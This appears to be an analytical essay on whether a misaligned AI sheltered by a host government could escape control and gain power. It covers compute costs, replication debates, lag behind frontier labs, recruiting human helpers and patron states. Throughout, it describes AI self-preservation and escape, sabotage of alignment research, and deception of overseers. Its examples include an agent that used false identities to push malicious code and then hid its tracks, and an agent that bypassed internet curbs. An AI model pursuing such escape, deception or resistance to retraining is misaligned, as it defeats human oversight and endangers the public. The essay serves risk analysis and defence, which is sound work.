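A haven would also make it sensible for the AI to buy machines instead of renting them. A site for 10,000 H100-equivalents costs $500 million to build and $200 million a year to rent, so building one pays for itself in about two and a half years, ignoring electricity and repairs. With the hazard rates used earlier for the growth model, an AI has about a 29 per cent chance of surviving that long without a haven, which would make buying a poor investment, and about a 78 per cent chance with one. A haven can therefore increase the AI's compute over several years even if the host contributes nothing, because the AI can invest in equipment it would otherwise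 expect to lose. The equipment loses value as newer chips appear, which reduces the gain.

Only a sponsor adds resources directly. Many governments could afford a $500 million site, which costs about as much as half a dozen modern fighter jets. But the sponsor could rent the chips to customers or use them for its own AI projects, so it would probably expect the AI to do something valuable in return.

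Even a generous sponsor would give the AI only a small share of the world's compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had 170 times METR's marker, and the world had 2,000 times the marker. To reach 1 per cent of the total, an AI would have needed 200,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of around $10 billion, and the number of chips needed rises every year. A haven could easily supply enough compute for thousands of copies to survive and commit crimes. Outside the United States, only China could offer an AI more than a few per cent of the world's compute, and its government would also be among those best able to control the AI.

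## Whether time in hiding works for the AI or against it

A haven could keep thousands of copies of an AI running for years, but the AI's opponents would have those years too. The AI comes closer to a takeover only if it uses the time better than they do. Most of the debate on this point concerns AIs that replicate without any host, but the same condition applies to a sheltered AI.

### The 2024 exchange on replication

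Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that the spread of an AI becomes irreversible once it can copy itself, cover its own costs and adapt fully to attempts to stop it. An agent that reliably earns more than its chips cost can pay for a second copy, and those copies can pay for more. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but thinks that by then nobody could eradicate the AI. People would have shared its weights across the internet, some copies could lie dormant on home computers, and a single surviving copy could start the spread again. Shutting down the internet to stop it would also stop food deliveries to cities.

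Segerie argues that natural selection could turn persistence into power. Copies that resist removal or acquire new abilities would outlast the others. An AI that modifies itself may also change its goals, and selection would favour goals that help it survive and expand. He put the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60 per cent if an AI reached full adaptation. He did not expect the first replicating AIs to kill everyone, and thought people might stop the early, clumsy ones.

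The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that he believed the opposite. Such an AI would live at the fringes of society and spend much of its effort evading the people trying to shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less compute. If it grew large enough to spend serious money, it would have to fool the police too. Ngo accepted that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do all of this. Among AIs of roughly human ability, he worried more about the millions that people would deliberately put to work, some on tasks as sensitive as AI research.

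Ngo compared replicating AIs to North Korea's weapons programme during an imagined race between the United States and China to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. The programme could cause trouble, but it would fall further behind the two leading countries each year. The comparison also fits what actually happened, though Ngo may not have intended this. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its isolation, and other governments are now reluctant to attack it, but it has not come to dominate other countries.

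Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that replication alone was not a compelling threat. But he thought the situation would look frightening once an AI that could replicate was even moderately good at improving itself, for instance by training successors. A human research project needs skilled employees, who are scarce and fairly easy to track, whereas a rogue AI that can do machine-learning research could supply its own researchers, perhaps in enormous numbers. Ngo answered that the more labour such an AI had, the easier it would be to detect. Greenblatt acknowledged that the laboratories would have vast amounts of AI labour too, and did not claim to know which side would benefit more.

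Hjalmar Wijk of METR defended a narrower claim, that rogue AIs of about human level might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. He thought they could survive as dozens or hundreds of separate cells. But he expected the world to keep them from most of the chip supply. He also expected their position to get worse over time, even if they were never fully shut down, as governments and companies handled newer chips with more care.

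Segerie's appeal to natural selection is the weakest part of his case. He accepted Ngo's point that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Selection also favours traits that help copies survive in their surroundings, which need not be traits that help them take over. Segerie himself mentions a simulation in which evolving organisms learned to play dead to avoid elimination. If people remove the most conspicuous copies, the survivors will tend to be those that avoid conspicuous actions such as buying large numbers of chips. A haven would ease this pressure, but the host would then decide which copies to keep, presumably the useful ones.

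### The argument resumes in 2026

The subject came up again in 2026 because *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* demonstrated that small open-weight models can drive worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine. Some readers took this as a sign that Segerie's replicating AIs had arrived. In an update of Ngo's argument, an online rebuttal claimed that an AI that escapes today enters a world where people already run millions of comparable models, many of them working on computer security. The rebuttal forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1 per cent of the compute used to run AI models, will not advance the frontier, and will not increase the risk to humanity's existence.

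That ceiling is still high. If half of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents run models and the rest train them, 1 per cent of the half running models is 100,000, ten times METR's marker of large scale. The rebuttal's author also narrowed the claim in later discussion, saying it was mostly about AIs behind the frontier. It might not apply to a model more capable than any other that seized its own developer's chips during training.

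Critics replied that a worm only has to be good at breaking in, copying itself and avoiding removal, and does not have to match the best models in general ability. It also steals its compute, while defenders pay for theirs. The rebuttal's author answered that the level of skill required is not fixed, because a worm that succeeds against today's networks may fail once frontier models have repeatedly attacked and repaired them. Both points seem right, but they concern different outcomes. A specialised worm could do severe damage to poorly defended companies for years. To take over, an AI would have to beat the best-defended organisations too, where it would face the frontier models directly.

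### How far behind a hidden AI would be

Recent growth rates make it possible to put rough numbers on Ngo's objection. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the rate for the newest models is uncertain. If horizons double every four months, an AI that starts level with the frontier and doesn't improve for a year will end up with an eighth of the frontier's horizon.

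To keep up by training its own models, the AI would need both better methods and more compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, to 170 times METR's marker of 10,000 H100-equivalents. On Egan's figure, better methods also make each chip nearly three times as productive over a year. At these rates, a leading laboratory's effective training power grows about 12-fold each year. An AI with compute at METR's marker and the same methods as OpenAI would therefore start about two years behind, if both spent the same share of their compute on training. Other estimates of the gain from better methods run as high as fivefold a year, which would shorten the delay to about 20 months.

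The delay would then grow. If the AI always had the latest methods but never bought another chip, it would fall another seven months behind each year. To stay only two years behind, it would have to quadruple its compute every year. If chip prices stayed constant, its yearly bill for chips would rise from $200 million to $800 million after one year, which is about the total of all ransomware payments in 2024, and to $3.2 billion after two.

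These calculations consider only compute and known training methods. Greenblatt raised the possibility that a sheltered AI with thousands of copies might find better methods. But researchers usually have to test ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips slows the search for methods too. The laboratories can set their own AIs the same problems and run many more tests. The sheltered AI would have to make an important discovery that laboratories with 170 times its compute had missed, and keep it secret long enough to benefit.

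### Hiding, self-improvement and resources

An escaped AI faces other difficulties besides a shortage of chips. Alexei Turchin argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that it has to do three things that interfere with each other: hide from people and other AIs, improve itself, and accumulate money, allies, compute and robots. Large training runs make it easier to notice. Gathering resources also attracts attention, and takes effort away from self-improvement, without which it has no advantage over other AIs.

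Turchin accepts that an AI could alternate between hiding, improving and accumulating. This would work if nothing else changed, but it is slower than growing with free access to compute, and other AI projects will keep advancing in the meantime. For example, if an AI's strength would double every six months with continuous work, lying low half the time would lengthen the doubling time to 12 months. The takeover threshold in the earlier growth model also doubled every 12 months, so the AI would no longer gain on it.

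A reader of Turchin's post objected that large training runs are not hard to keep secret, since outsiders know no details of the runs at Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two young American AI companies, or at many smaller laboratories. Turchin conceded the point but replied that the firms that supply their data centres presumably know who their customers are. This is a fair answer for an AI that rents chips in an ordinary country. Even if the details of a run are secret, the data centre's owner knows who ordered it and can refuse the customer or answer questions from the police.

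The answer does not work in a haven, because a host that wants the AI to stay will not act on what it knows about the AI. A haven therefore removes much of the conflict that Turchin describes, since the AI no longer has to hide from the people nearest to it. It may still want to hide from everyone else. If foreign governments saw it training large models, they would have a reason to strengthen their defences and restrict the host's supply of chips, and the AI might prefer to delay that.

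Earning money also conflicts with self-improvement. Chips that are training a model cannot serve customers, so a large training run would cost the AI the income that pays for them. A laboratory faces the same choice, but it can pay for training with investors' money. Crime might not replace the lost income, because *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicts that drug cartels and hostile intelligence agencies will run their own criminal AIs more cheaply than a lone rogue could. An AI in a haven might have to rely on its host to pay for self-improvement.

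### Borrowing better models

An AI may not need to train anything, because it could download each new open-weight model and run it in place of the last one. Segerie relied partly on this in his reply to Ngo, arguing that a replicating AI would benefit from the work of the open-source community, which constantly finds ways to make models smaller and cheaper to run. The AI would remain behind the most capable models but keep improving as they did, at almost no cost.

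*Personality Self-Replicators* describes existing agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source system in which a few text files define an agent that runs on a separate language model. Such an agent can reproduce by copying only its text files, whereas current models would have difficulty copying their own weights out of a laboratory. However, the agent depends more on outside resources, since whoever provides the model can cut it off. An agent that ran an open-weight model on its host's machines would avoid this dependence. According to the post, these agents are hard to shut down, much like computer viruses, but are not a likely threat to humanity's existence.

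An AI with few chips does much better by borrowing an open model than by training its own. Epoch AI found that open models' cyber abilities lag the frontier by six to seven months, much less than the two-year delay calculated above. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought that specialised software that helps a model plan and use tools is worth roughly another six months. If so, an open model with such software could come close to a frontier model without it, although the defenders can build such software too.

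However, borrowing only lets the AI keep pace, because the defenders can download the same open models and also have closed ones that the AI does not. Suppose the frontier model has a time horizon of 16 hours, the horizon doubles every four months, and open models are six and a half months behind. The best open model then has a horizon of about five hours. A year later, the frontier is at 128 hours and the best open model is at about 41. The borrowed model's horizon is eight times longer than before, but still only about a third of the frontier's. If the threshold for takeover rises with the frontier, survival and borrowing alone never bring the AI closer to it, and any gain would have to come from money, chips or allies.

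Another problem for a rogue AI that borrows a new model is that the model may not share its aims. The model's developer trained it for different purposes, and may have trained it to refuse to commit crimes or to report them. A rogue AI that hands its money, accounts and plans to such a model takes much the same risk that people take when they hand responsibility to an AI. It could train the new model further to suit its own goals, but it would need a reliable way to check whether the training had worked, and human researchers do not yet have one.

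The Hugging Face incident showed that a project can outlast the model that began it, since agents running on a different model continued work that earlier agents had left behind. But those agents all came from one developer, which had set them similar tasks, and a few still refused to take part. Written instructions might work less well on another developer's model, particularly for an aim as unusual as taking over the world. This would matter less to an AI that cared only about survival, since it could accept almost any successor that kept the operation going.

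Theft would avoid the delay. Another participant in the 2024 exchange asked why an AI with good hacking skills would need to improve itself when it could steal the laboratories' progress. One successful theft could bring it level with the frontier for a few months, which might be enough if it already had plenty of chips and allies. But to stay level, the AI would have to repeat the theft, each time against defenders with newer models, and it would still have to work out whether the stolen model shared its aims.

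### Whether defenders use the time

The comparison so far has been with frontier models, but these only protect people if someone uses them for defence. A cybersecurity practitioner who joined the 2026 discussion estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a few weeks of targeted attack by a moderately skilled criminal group. He admitted he was biased, because clients often call him while they are being hacked, but said he had tried to allow for this. Many firms do not even use the simple scripts that would find their worst weaknesses. He worries more about machines still running Windows XP, an operating system from 2001, than about undiscovered flaws that a brilliant AI might find.

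If this is typical, the capability needed to cause many kinds of harm rises much more slowly than frontier capability. An AI that uses open models could then gain on the defenses of the average hospital or factory even as it falls further behind the best laboratory in absolute terms. That would help it steal money and compute, but would help less against well-defended targets such as leading laboratories. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well governments protect their older systems.

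The defenders' effort also depends on whether they feel threatened. One participant in the 2024 exchange gave only about a 60 per cent chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs. He knew of no law anywhere against such an AI existing if it obeyed other laws, and expected people to ask for proof of harm before acting. A quiet AI that did small jobs might be left alone for years. Segerie similarly worries that governments will do little about open-weight models without a major warning.

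The 2026 rebuttal suggests instead that rogue agents could make humanity safer by causing visible but limited harm. Companies would then improve their security, and governments would gain practice against a non-human opponent. Its critics doubt that the harm would teach people so much. They think rogue agents might become a nuisance that people learn to tolerate, like spam. That outcome would be better for a patient AI in a haven, because its opponents would spend the time getting used to rogue agents.

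### A slowdown at the laboratories

The two-year delay and the constant gap of six and a half months are both based on the assumption that the frontier keeps moving, but in 2026 some frontier development stopped. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September it announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

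Short pauses at one company hardly help a hidden AI catch up. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8 per cent in two weeks, and other laboratories kept working. A long halt across the whole frontier would help more, but how much depends on where the hidden AI gets its models. An AI that trained its own on 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about five years to make up a 170-fold deficit in compute if methods kept improving at Egan's rate, or three years if it also doubled its compute every year. Methods would probably improve more slowly while the laboratories were halted, so catching up could take longer.

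A hidden AI that used open-weight models would catch up much sooner if the halt applied only to closed laboratories. Open-weight developers could match closed models' cyber abilities in six or seven months, or somewhat later if they depend on learning from those models. The hidden AI would then have models as good as the defenders' best. A slowdown that included open-weight developers would remove this advantage.

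Greenblatt's main worry in 2024 was that people might want to slow down AI development because misalignment looked dangerous, and that rogue AIs that kept improving would make this harder. He guessed that quite powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate on a large slowdown could also severely restrict rogue AIs. Greenblatt gave this a probability of perhaps 60 per cent, which he thought was too low for people to feel comfortable.

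Ngo's reply applies to a slowdown that governments organise and enforce. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's pauses, because a company can stop its own training without gaining any power over machines in other countries. A safe haven is also an obvious gap in a worldwide agreement, since its government has already refused to cooperate against the AI. Still, if the United States and China both took part, the agreement would cover the largest stocks of chips, and a small host country would need years to turn the remaining chips into a lead.

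According to the 2026 rebuttal, defenders should win because they can use frontier models, but their prospects would be worse if laboratories could train those models and not release them. A pause in training would let defenders keep their current models, whereas a pause in use could take away their best tools while a sheltered AI kept its own. A government that wanted a slowdown could limit this damage by letting trusted defenders keep using existing models.

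### Hiding compared with staying inside a laboratory

A misaligned AI would find the most compute at the company that built it. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was 17,000 H100-equivalents, well above METR's marker. An AI that could use that much unnoticed would not have to rent compute or keep a host's goodwill. Wiblin, reporting on METR's work in May 2026, says METR found that AI models at four leading companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

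An AI inside a company could also influence the models that come after it. In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, expects most of the direct danger of takeover to come from models more intelligent than people. But he thinks the decisive mistake may happen earlier, when models of about human ability start doing most of the research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In his example, a company uses a misaligned model to run tests for misalignment, and the model secretly distorts the results so that its successors inherit its goal.

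Such a model would need to understand its situation, plan, follow the plan consistently across many copies, and avoid suspicion. It would not have to outgrow anyone, because the company would supply the chips, the researchers and the improvements. It could also help shape the next model, and so avoid the borrower's problem of entrusting everything to a model with different aims. The scenario depends on the company failing to notice for a long time, and Hubinger calls these thoughts rough and likely to change.

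Greenblatt argued in 2024 that replicating AIs deserved more concern than Ngo gave them, but he also thinks AIs are more likely to take over by staying put. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that in the most plausible story, humans give the AIs everything they need. The AIs sabotage research into their own alignment but otherwise do nothing aggressive. They help cure diseases and expand industry, and people conclude that AI has turned out well.

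An AI that stays inside the company faces the deadline Karnofsky discussed, because the company may replace it with a model that has other goals. The company can also retrain it, read its records or restrict its tools. An AI that expects to lose its position soon might reasonably prefer a haven, even one with few chips. But fleeing would reveal that it was misaligned, and might lead the company to examine similar models more closely.

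Turchin describes an arrangement that would give the AI both protection and compute. In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, the escaped AI's main competitor is an AI that pretends to be aligned and forms a pact with the owner of a large AI company. The owner wants to reach superintelligence first, and the AI offers to make that happen. The AI can then train openly with the company's chips and money, so the three tasks no longer conflict. Turchin expects the AI to dispose of the owner eventually, perhaps immediately after a takeover or millions of years later.

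His evidence that such pacts may be forming is thin. He lists signs such as billionaires calling superintelligence desirable, its risks acceptable and rival projects irresponsible, but people who sincerely hold these views would talk the same way. An owner would also need employees, directors and a government to cooperate, and any of them might object. The comparison with an escaped AI is more convincing. An owner who shields an AI from his staff and regulators is doing what a host government would do, but with far more compute than almost any host could provide.

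## Recruiting people and winning over the host government

A sheltered AI that trails the leading laboratories in skill could still become more powerful by acquiring allies. It will need some people in any case, to replace failed parts, refuel the generator, let the electrician in and own property. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary, points out that no legal system grants personhood to an AI that hires workers, so a human or a company must sign its leases and employ its staff. The AI also needs officials who will refuse if foreign governments demand its removal.

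The AI would have to offer something in return for help. Wages would be enough for most workers. A government might want software, research, intelligence from its rivals' networks, or help with cyberattacks and military planning. How much influence the AI gains from these services depends on whether the people involved know they are dealing with a misaligned AI and whether they can switch it off.

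### Could robots replace people?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a catastrophe in which an AI needs hardly any human help. One person releases a capable agent without safeguards. The agent uses the tactics of a rogue state such as North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It spreads copies of itself across data centres, pays for larger projects with stolen money, and blackmails opponents with material from cameras and private messages. It then hacks humanoid robots, which several companies are developing for warehouses and homes, and uses them to spread biological weapons. Once people can no longer resist, it slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, taking longer than a human lifetime if necessary.

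The paper calls this sequence straightforward but leaves out several difficult steps. After designing a weapon, the AI would still need a laboratory, materials and a way to test it. The robots would have to be skilled enough for the job and present in enough places, and their makers and owners would have to either not notice or not switch them off in time.

The hardest step comes between the attack and the rebuilding. An epidemic that disables the AI's opponents also disables the people who run the power stations and networks it depends on, so the AI needs another way to keep running while it rebuilds. It might get by on a few servers with their own power supply and chips salvaged from abandoned data centres, but only if robots could already do the repairs. An AI with robots that capable would be powerful before it attacked anyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how it would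 reach that point. They do say that their scenario is one simplified version and that other plans might be faster and rely less on robots.

The comparison with North Korea also overlooks that North Korea is a state, with territory, an army and officials who can turn stolen money into goods. An AI that only copies its hacking has none of these. A haven could supply them, along with workshops and laboratories. But the host's own citizens would be among the victims of a worldwide epidemic, so a government that understood the plan would have strong reason to stop it. Until robots can do far more, even this plan seems to need human helpers, and the AI would have to deceive those working closest to it, perhaps for years.

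### Helpers who do not know whom they serve

The easiest people to recruit are those who think they are doing an ordinary job. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that an AI agent can already act in the physical world by hiring people through freelance sites. He compares the agent to the planner in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. Someone might carry a parcel or photograph a building without learning why. The helper's legal guilt would probably depend on what they knew, and an AI cannot have criminal intent, so it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible for the crime.

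The website RentAHuman now offers this kind of labour directly to AI agents. The company says that more than 776,000 people have signed up. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 job offers that were public on the site on 20 February 2026. About a third were posted through channels built for software. The median pay was $25 per worker. At that price, 10,000 errands would cost $250,000, less than half a day's rent for 10,000 H100-equivalents. An AI that could afford its chips could therefore easily afford errands. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI had hired them, because the site labelled nearly every employer as human, including all those that used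 the software channels.

Some of the offers were for dubious work, such as opening accounts for someone else or standing in for another person. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 offers with one false alarm, but the site did not apply such rules. Ordinary platforms could therefore make this kind of recruitment harder with little downside, though a platform based in a haven could decline to screen offers.

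There is less evidence that AIs are hiring people on their own initiative. A job that arrives through a software channel may still come from a person, as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge. People had sent about 51,000 applications for 12,049 places, but employers had filled only 295 places. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* recounts how a *Wired* reporter offered his services for $20 an hour, then $5, and heard nothing. He did get one job, delivering flowers to Anthropic, but it turned out to be a marketing stunt. He did not deliver the flowers, and when he ignored the agent in charge, it sent him ten messages and then began emailing him at work.

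A shop in San Francisco is better evidence that an AI can manage people. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Good Morning America reports that Luna admitted to being an AI when applicants asked, but did not always say so at the start. It offered some people a job after about three minutes on the phone.

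Andon Labs kept the legal powers for itself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that the shop's two full-time workers are formally employees of the company, which guarantees their pay. When Luna recommended dismissing someone after months of warnings, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Another of the company's agents lost track of orders when about 25 journalists made requests at once, and recorded purchases it had not made. A rogue AI would need somebody to do what Andon Labs did, and would have to manage more complicated work than running a shop.

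Unwitting helpers are best suited to short jobs that reveal little about the larger purpose. A big data centre needs the same technicians for years, and they will form an idea of what the machines are doing. Unwitting helpers also give the AI no protection, because a courier who believes he works for a marketing firm has no reason to lie to the police about who paid him.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

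Agents have also tried to get help by deceiving people rather than hiring them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) adds detail about the agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, that used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The agent researched the project's maintainers. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent messages and files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them.

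Besides the maintainer who refused, a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Other agents were more useful. One left public messages offering to collaborate with any others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The test conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often agents would try to manipulate people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI is also unsure how far the agent realised that it was dealing with real people. But it says that in several cases the attempt nearly succeeded, and failed because people were vigilant. An AI that approached a thousand projects would need only one careless maintainer, though any of the people it approached could raise the alarm.

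### Persuasion and lasting loyalty

A paid courier can do a job without knowing about the AI, but an AI needs a supporter who knows what it is if it wants someone to keep its secrets or defend it in public. Recent experiments show that AI systems are very good at changing people's minds in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments for the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

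In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still did better than every group:

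| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

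The AI's advantage seems to come from writing long messages quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage might therefore disappear in a meeting with a minister, where it would have to speak at a normal pace. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which would help an AI that lied.

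Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, up to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

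Staying loyal to a rogue AI would take much more than a changed opinion or a few pence. A supporter might have to hide equipment, lie to colleagues and risk prison, all while friends and the police argued against it. The participants talked to a stranger once or a few times, at no risk to themselves. An AI could talk to the same person every day. Nobody yet knows how much difference this would make, and Hackenburg and colleagues want researchers to test whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow.

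Krook describes a longer relationship, between a young man, Jaswant Singh Chail, and his chatbot companion. In 2021 Chail told the chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. He was carrying a crossbow on royal grounds when police arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. But Chail was mentally ill and had formed the plan himself, and the chatbot had no goal of its own. The case shows that someone may take a grave risk after long conversations with an AI, but not that an AI can choose a person and make him loyal.

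An AI could recruit supporters by talking to thousands of people and keeping the few who responded. Suppose that one person in 10,000 becomes a committed supporter and one in 1,000 reports the approach to the police. The AI then gains one supporter for every ten reports. In most countries, ten reports would probably start an investigation. The host's police might ignore them, so recruiting locally would be much safer in a haven. To exert power beyond the haven, the AI would need some supporters abroad, who would still face arrest.

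### Why a government might refuse to switch the AI off

A host government can protect an AI more effectively than any number of private supporters, and it may do so without sympathizing with it. Many governments already worry about depending on foreign technology. *AI sovereignty* is a loose term for a country's ability to make its own choices about building and using AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* draws on a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment. It reports that after the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, reaction abroad focused on the fear that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI. Dangers such as rogue agents have received much less attention in debates about AI sovereignty, because many countries consider them remote or less urgent than economic problems and access to the technology.

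A foreign demand to shut down an AI in a local data centre could easily look like another use of that switch. Officials might suspect that the United States wanted to remove a competitor, especially if the AI was doing profitable work. They might also be unable to tell a rogue AI from a local project that had adapted an open-weight model, and the proof might be intelligence that the United States would not share. The workshop was about access to AI products, so it is an inference that governments would react the same way to a fugitive AI. But a government would only need to distrust the accuser to refuse the demand, which is much more likely than wanting to help the AI.

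The same motive could also work against the AI. A government that resents foreign control over its technology is unlikely to want an AI on its territory that ignores government orders. It might reject the American demand and then seize the machines, in which case the AI would escape its foreign pursuers but lose its independence.

Other governments can also offer something in return for cooperation. The Stanford memo suggests that the United States could guarantee access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. These could include a promise to remove rogue AIs. However, the memo casts doubt on such bargains because many governments do not trust American assurances. It suggests they would work best with countries that have something the United States wants, such as Brazil's energy or India's data. Those countries would also be best placed to refuse, though perhaps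 only once, because withholding a resource gives customers a reason to find another supplier.

These attitudes could change quickly. According to the memo, governments may care more about shared safety if widely available models cause serious harm across borders. So an AI in a haven would have a reason to act quietly, because a large attack could persuade its host that the foreign warnings were true.

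### The bargain with a patron

A government that uses the AI can help it far more than one that merely tolerates it. It can supply chips and electricity, present the AI as a national research project, and have its diplomats reject foreign complaints. It might also let the AI help plan military operations or control weapons. This support is the quickest way for an AI without robots, legal status or an army to get the equivalent of all three.

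But the patron would still control most of them. If an AI runs cyberattacks for a ministry, the ministry becomes more powerful. The AI gains power of its own only if it can direct those attacks where the ministry does not want them. The patron can also shut the AI down, and since the weights are on the patron's machines, its engineers may be able to copy them and train the copy to obey.

The patron's option to retrain the AI limits how much time the AI can keep for itself. Suppose the AI spends a share *s* of its working time on its own projects, and a retrained copy would keep a share *r* of its usefulness but work only for the patron. The patron gets 1 − *s* from the AI as it is and *r* from the copy, so it does better by retraining whenever *r* is greater than 1 − *s*. If retraining would make the AI a tenth less useful, the patron does better by retraining once the AI keeps more than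 a tenth of its time. The AI can stay independent by keeping little time for itself, but then it grows slowly.

In practice the patron may not know how much the AI is keeping, and could not be sure that retraining had worked, since a model might hide its old aims. The AI could threaten to withhold its best work, or leave copies and valuable information outside the patron's reach. All of this improves the AI's position, but it also gives a suspicious patron more reason to act before the AI has made such preparations.

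Competition from other models weakens the AI's position over time. An AI that escaped with the weights of a frontier model might offer abilities the patron could not get elsewhere. But open-weight models are only months behind, so within a year the patron could probably download a comparable model for free. That model might have its own flaws, but foreign governments would not be demanding its removal. To remain worth protecting, the AI would need to offer something else the patron could not easily replace.

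The host government could come to depend on the AI too much to switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how organisations may hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people lose the skills to take them back and switching the AI off would do enormous damage. They are writing about whole societies that rely on AI they consider trustworthy. A small state might reach the same point sooner, since it has fewer experts who could take over the work. If the AI managed the electricity grid, the tax system and part of the army, the government might not dare to switch it off, even though it still could.

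An AI could also make itself indispensable to a ruler rather than to the country. A president who fears a coup may put up with foreign complaints about an AI if it watches his generals. The AI would then know a good deal about him that he would want kept secret. This is perhaps the most plausible way for a weak AI to gain real influence over a government, because the AI has to satisfy only one person. It is also precarious, since the president's successor might want to destroy the AI for the same reasons the president kept it.

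An AI that becomes more useful to its patron can also look more threatening to the patron's rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage an AI project that could give another country dominance or that its own government might fail to control. They expect methods to range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Their argument is about great powers, but a rogue AI working for a hostile government would raise both fears, and a small patron would be less able to retaliate. Military help, which a patron might value most, is therefore also the most likely to provoke an attack on the data centre. A cautious patron would keep the AI's work small or secret, which would leave the AI with less hardware and fewer people under its influence.

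## Isolation and the risk of being cut off

Much of what a sheltered AI depends on, such as network connections, spare parts, fuel and customers, comes from across the border, where its opponents can try to block it. The argument that a haven helps the AI take over holds only if those opponents fail or act too late.

### What an AI needs to keep running

Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI depends on to survive: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. An AI needs all five to operate worldwide, but he thinks some are "independently sufficient" for local survival. That cannot be literally true of any single item, since a data centre does nothing without electricity. A more plausible reading is that a local AI needs only some of the five. One data centre with its own power station could run an AI for years without a network connection. It would not need robots as long as people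 did the repairs, or a chip factory until its spares ran out.

He ranks the five roughly by how much shutting them down would harm people, from data centres (least) to power (most). His measures against an AI follow a similar scale. The mildest affect at most one facility. The next level includes closing groups of data centres, disabling robots and cutting or dividing networks. At the top level, governments shut down power and production, probably disrupting medical care, food and water for billions of people. He recommends each level only when the incident threatens more damage than the response would cause.

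When the AI is in a haven, only its host can use the mildest measure on this scale. If the AI occupies one building, the host could stop it by switching off the power. Outsiders have to cut off a region, put pressure on a government or send in a military force, all of which harm many more people.

### Why containment can leave the AI alive

Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI may survive containment, because the urgent task is to stop the damage from growing. Responders can cut a network before they know where every copy is, but finding and deleting the copies takes much longer. He therefore leaves that work to a later stage, which he calls threat neutralisation.

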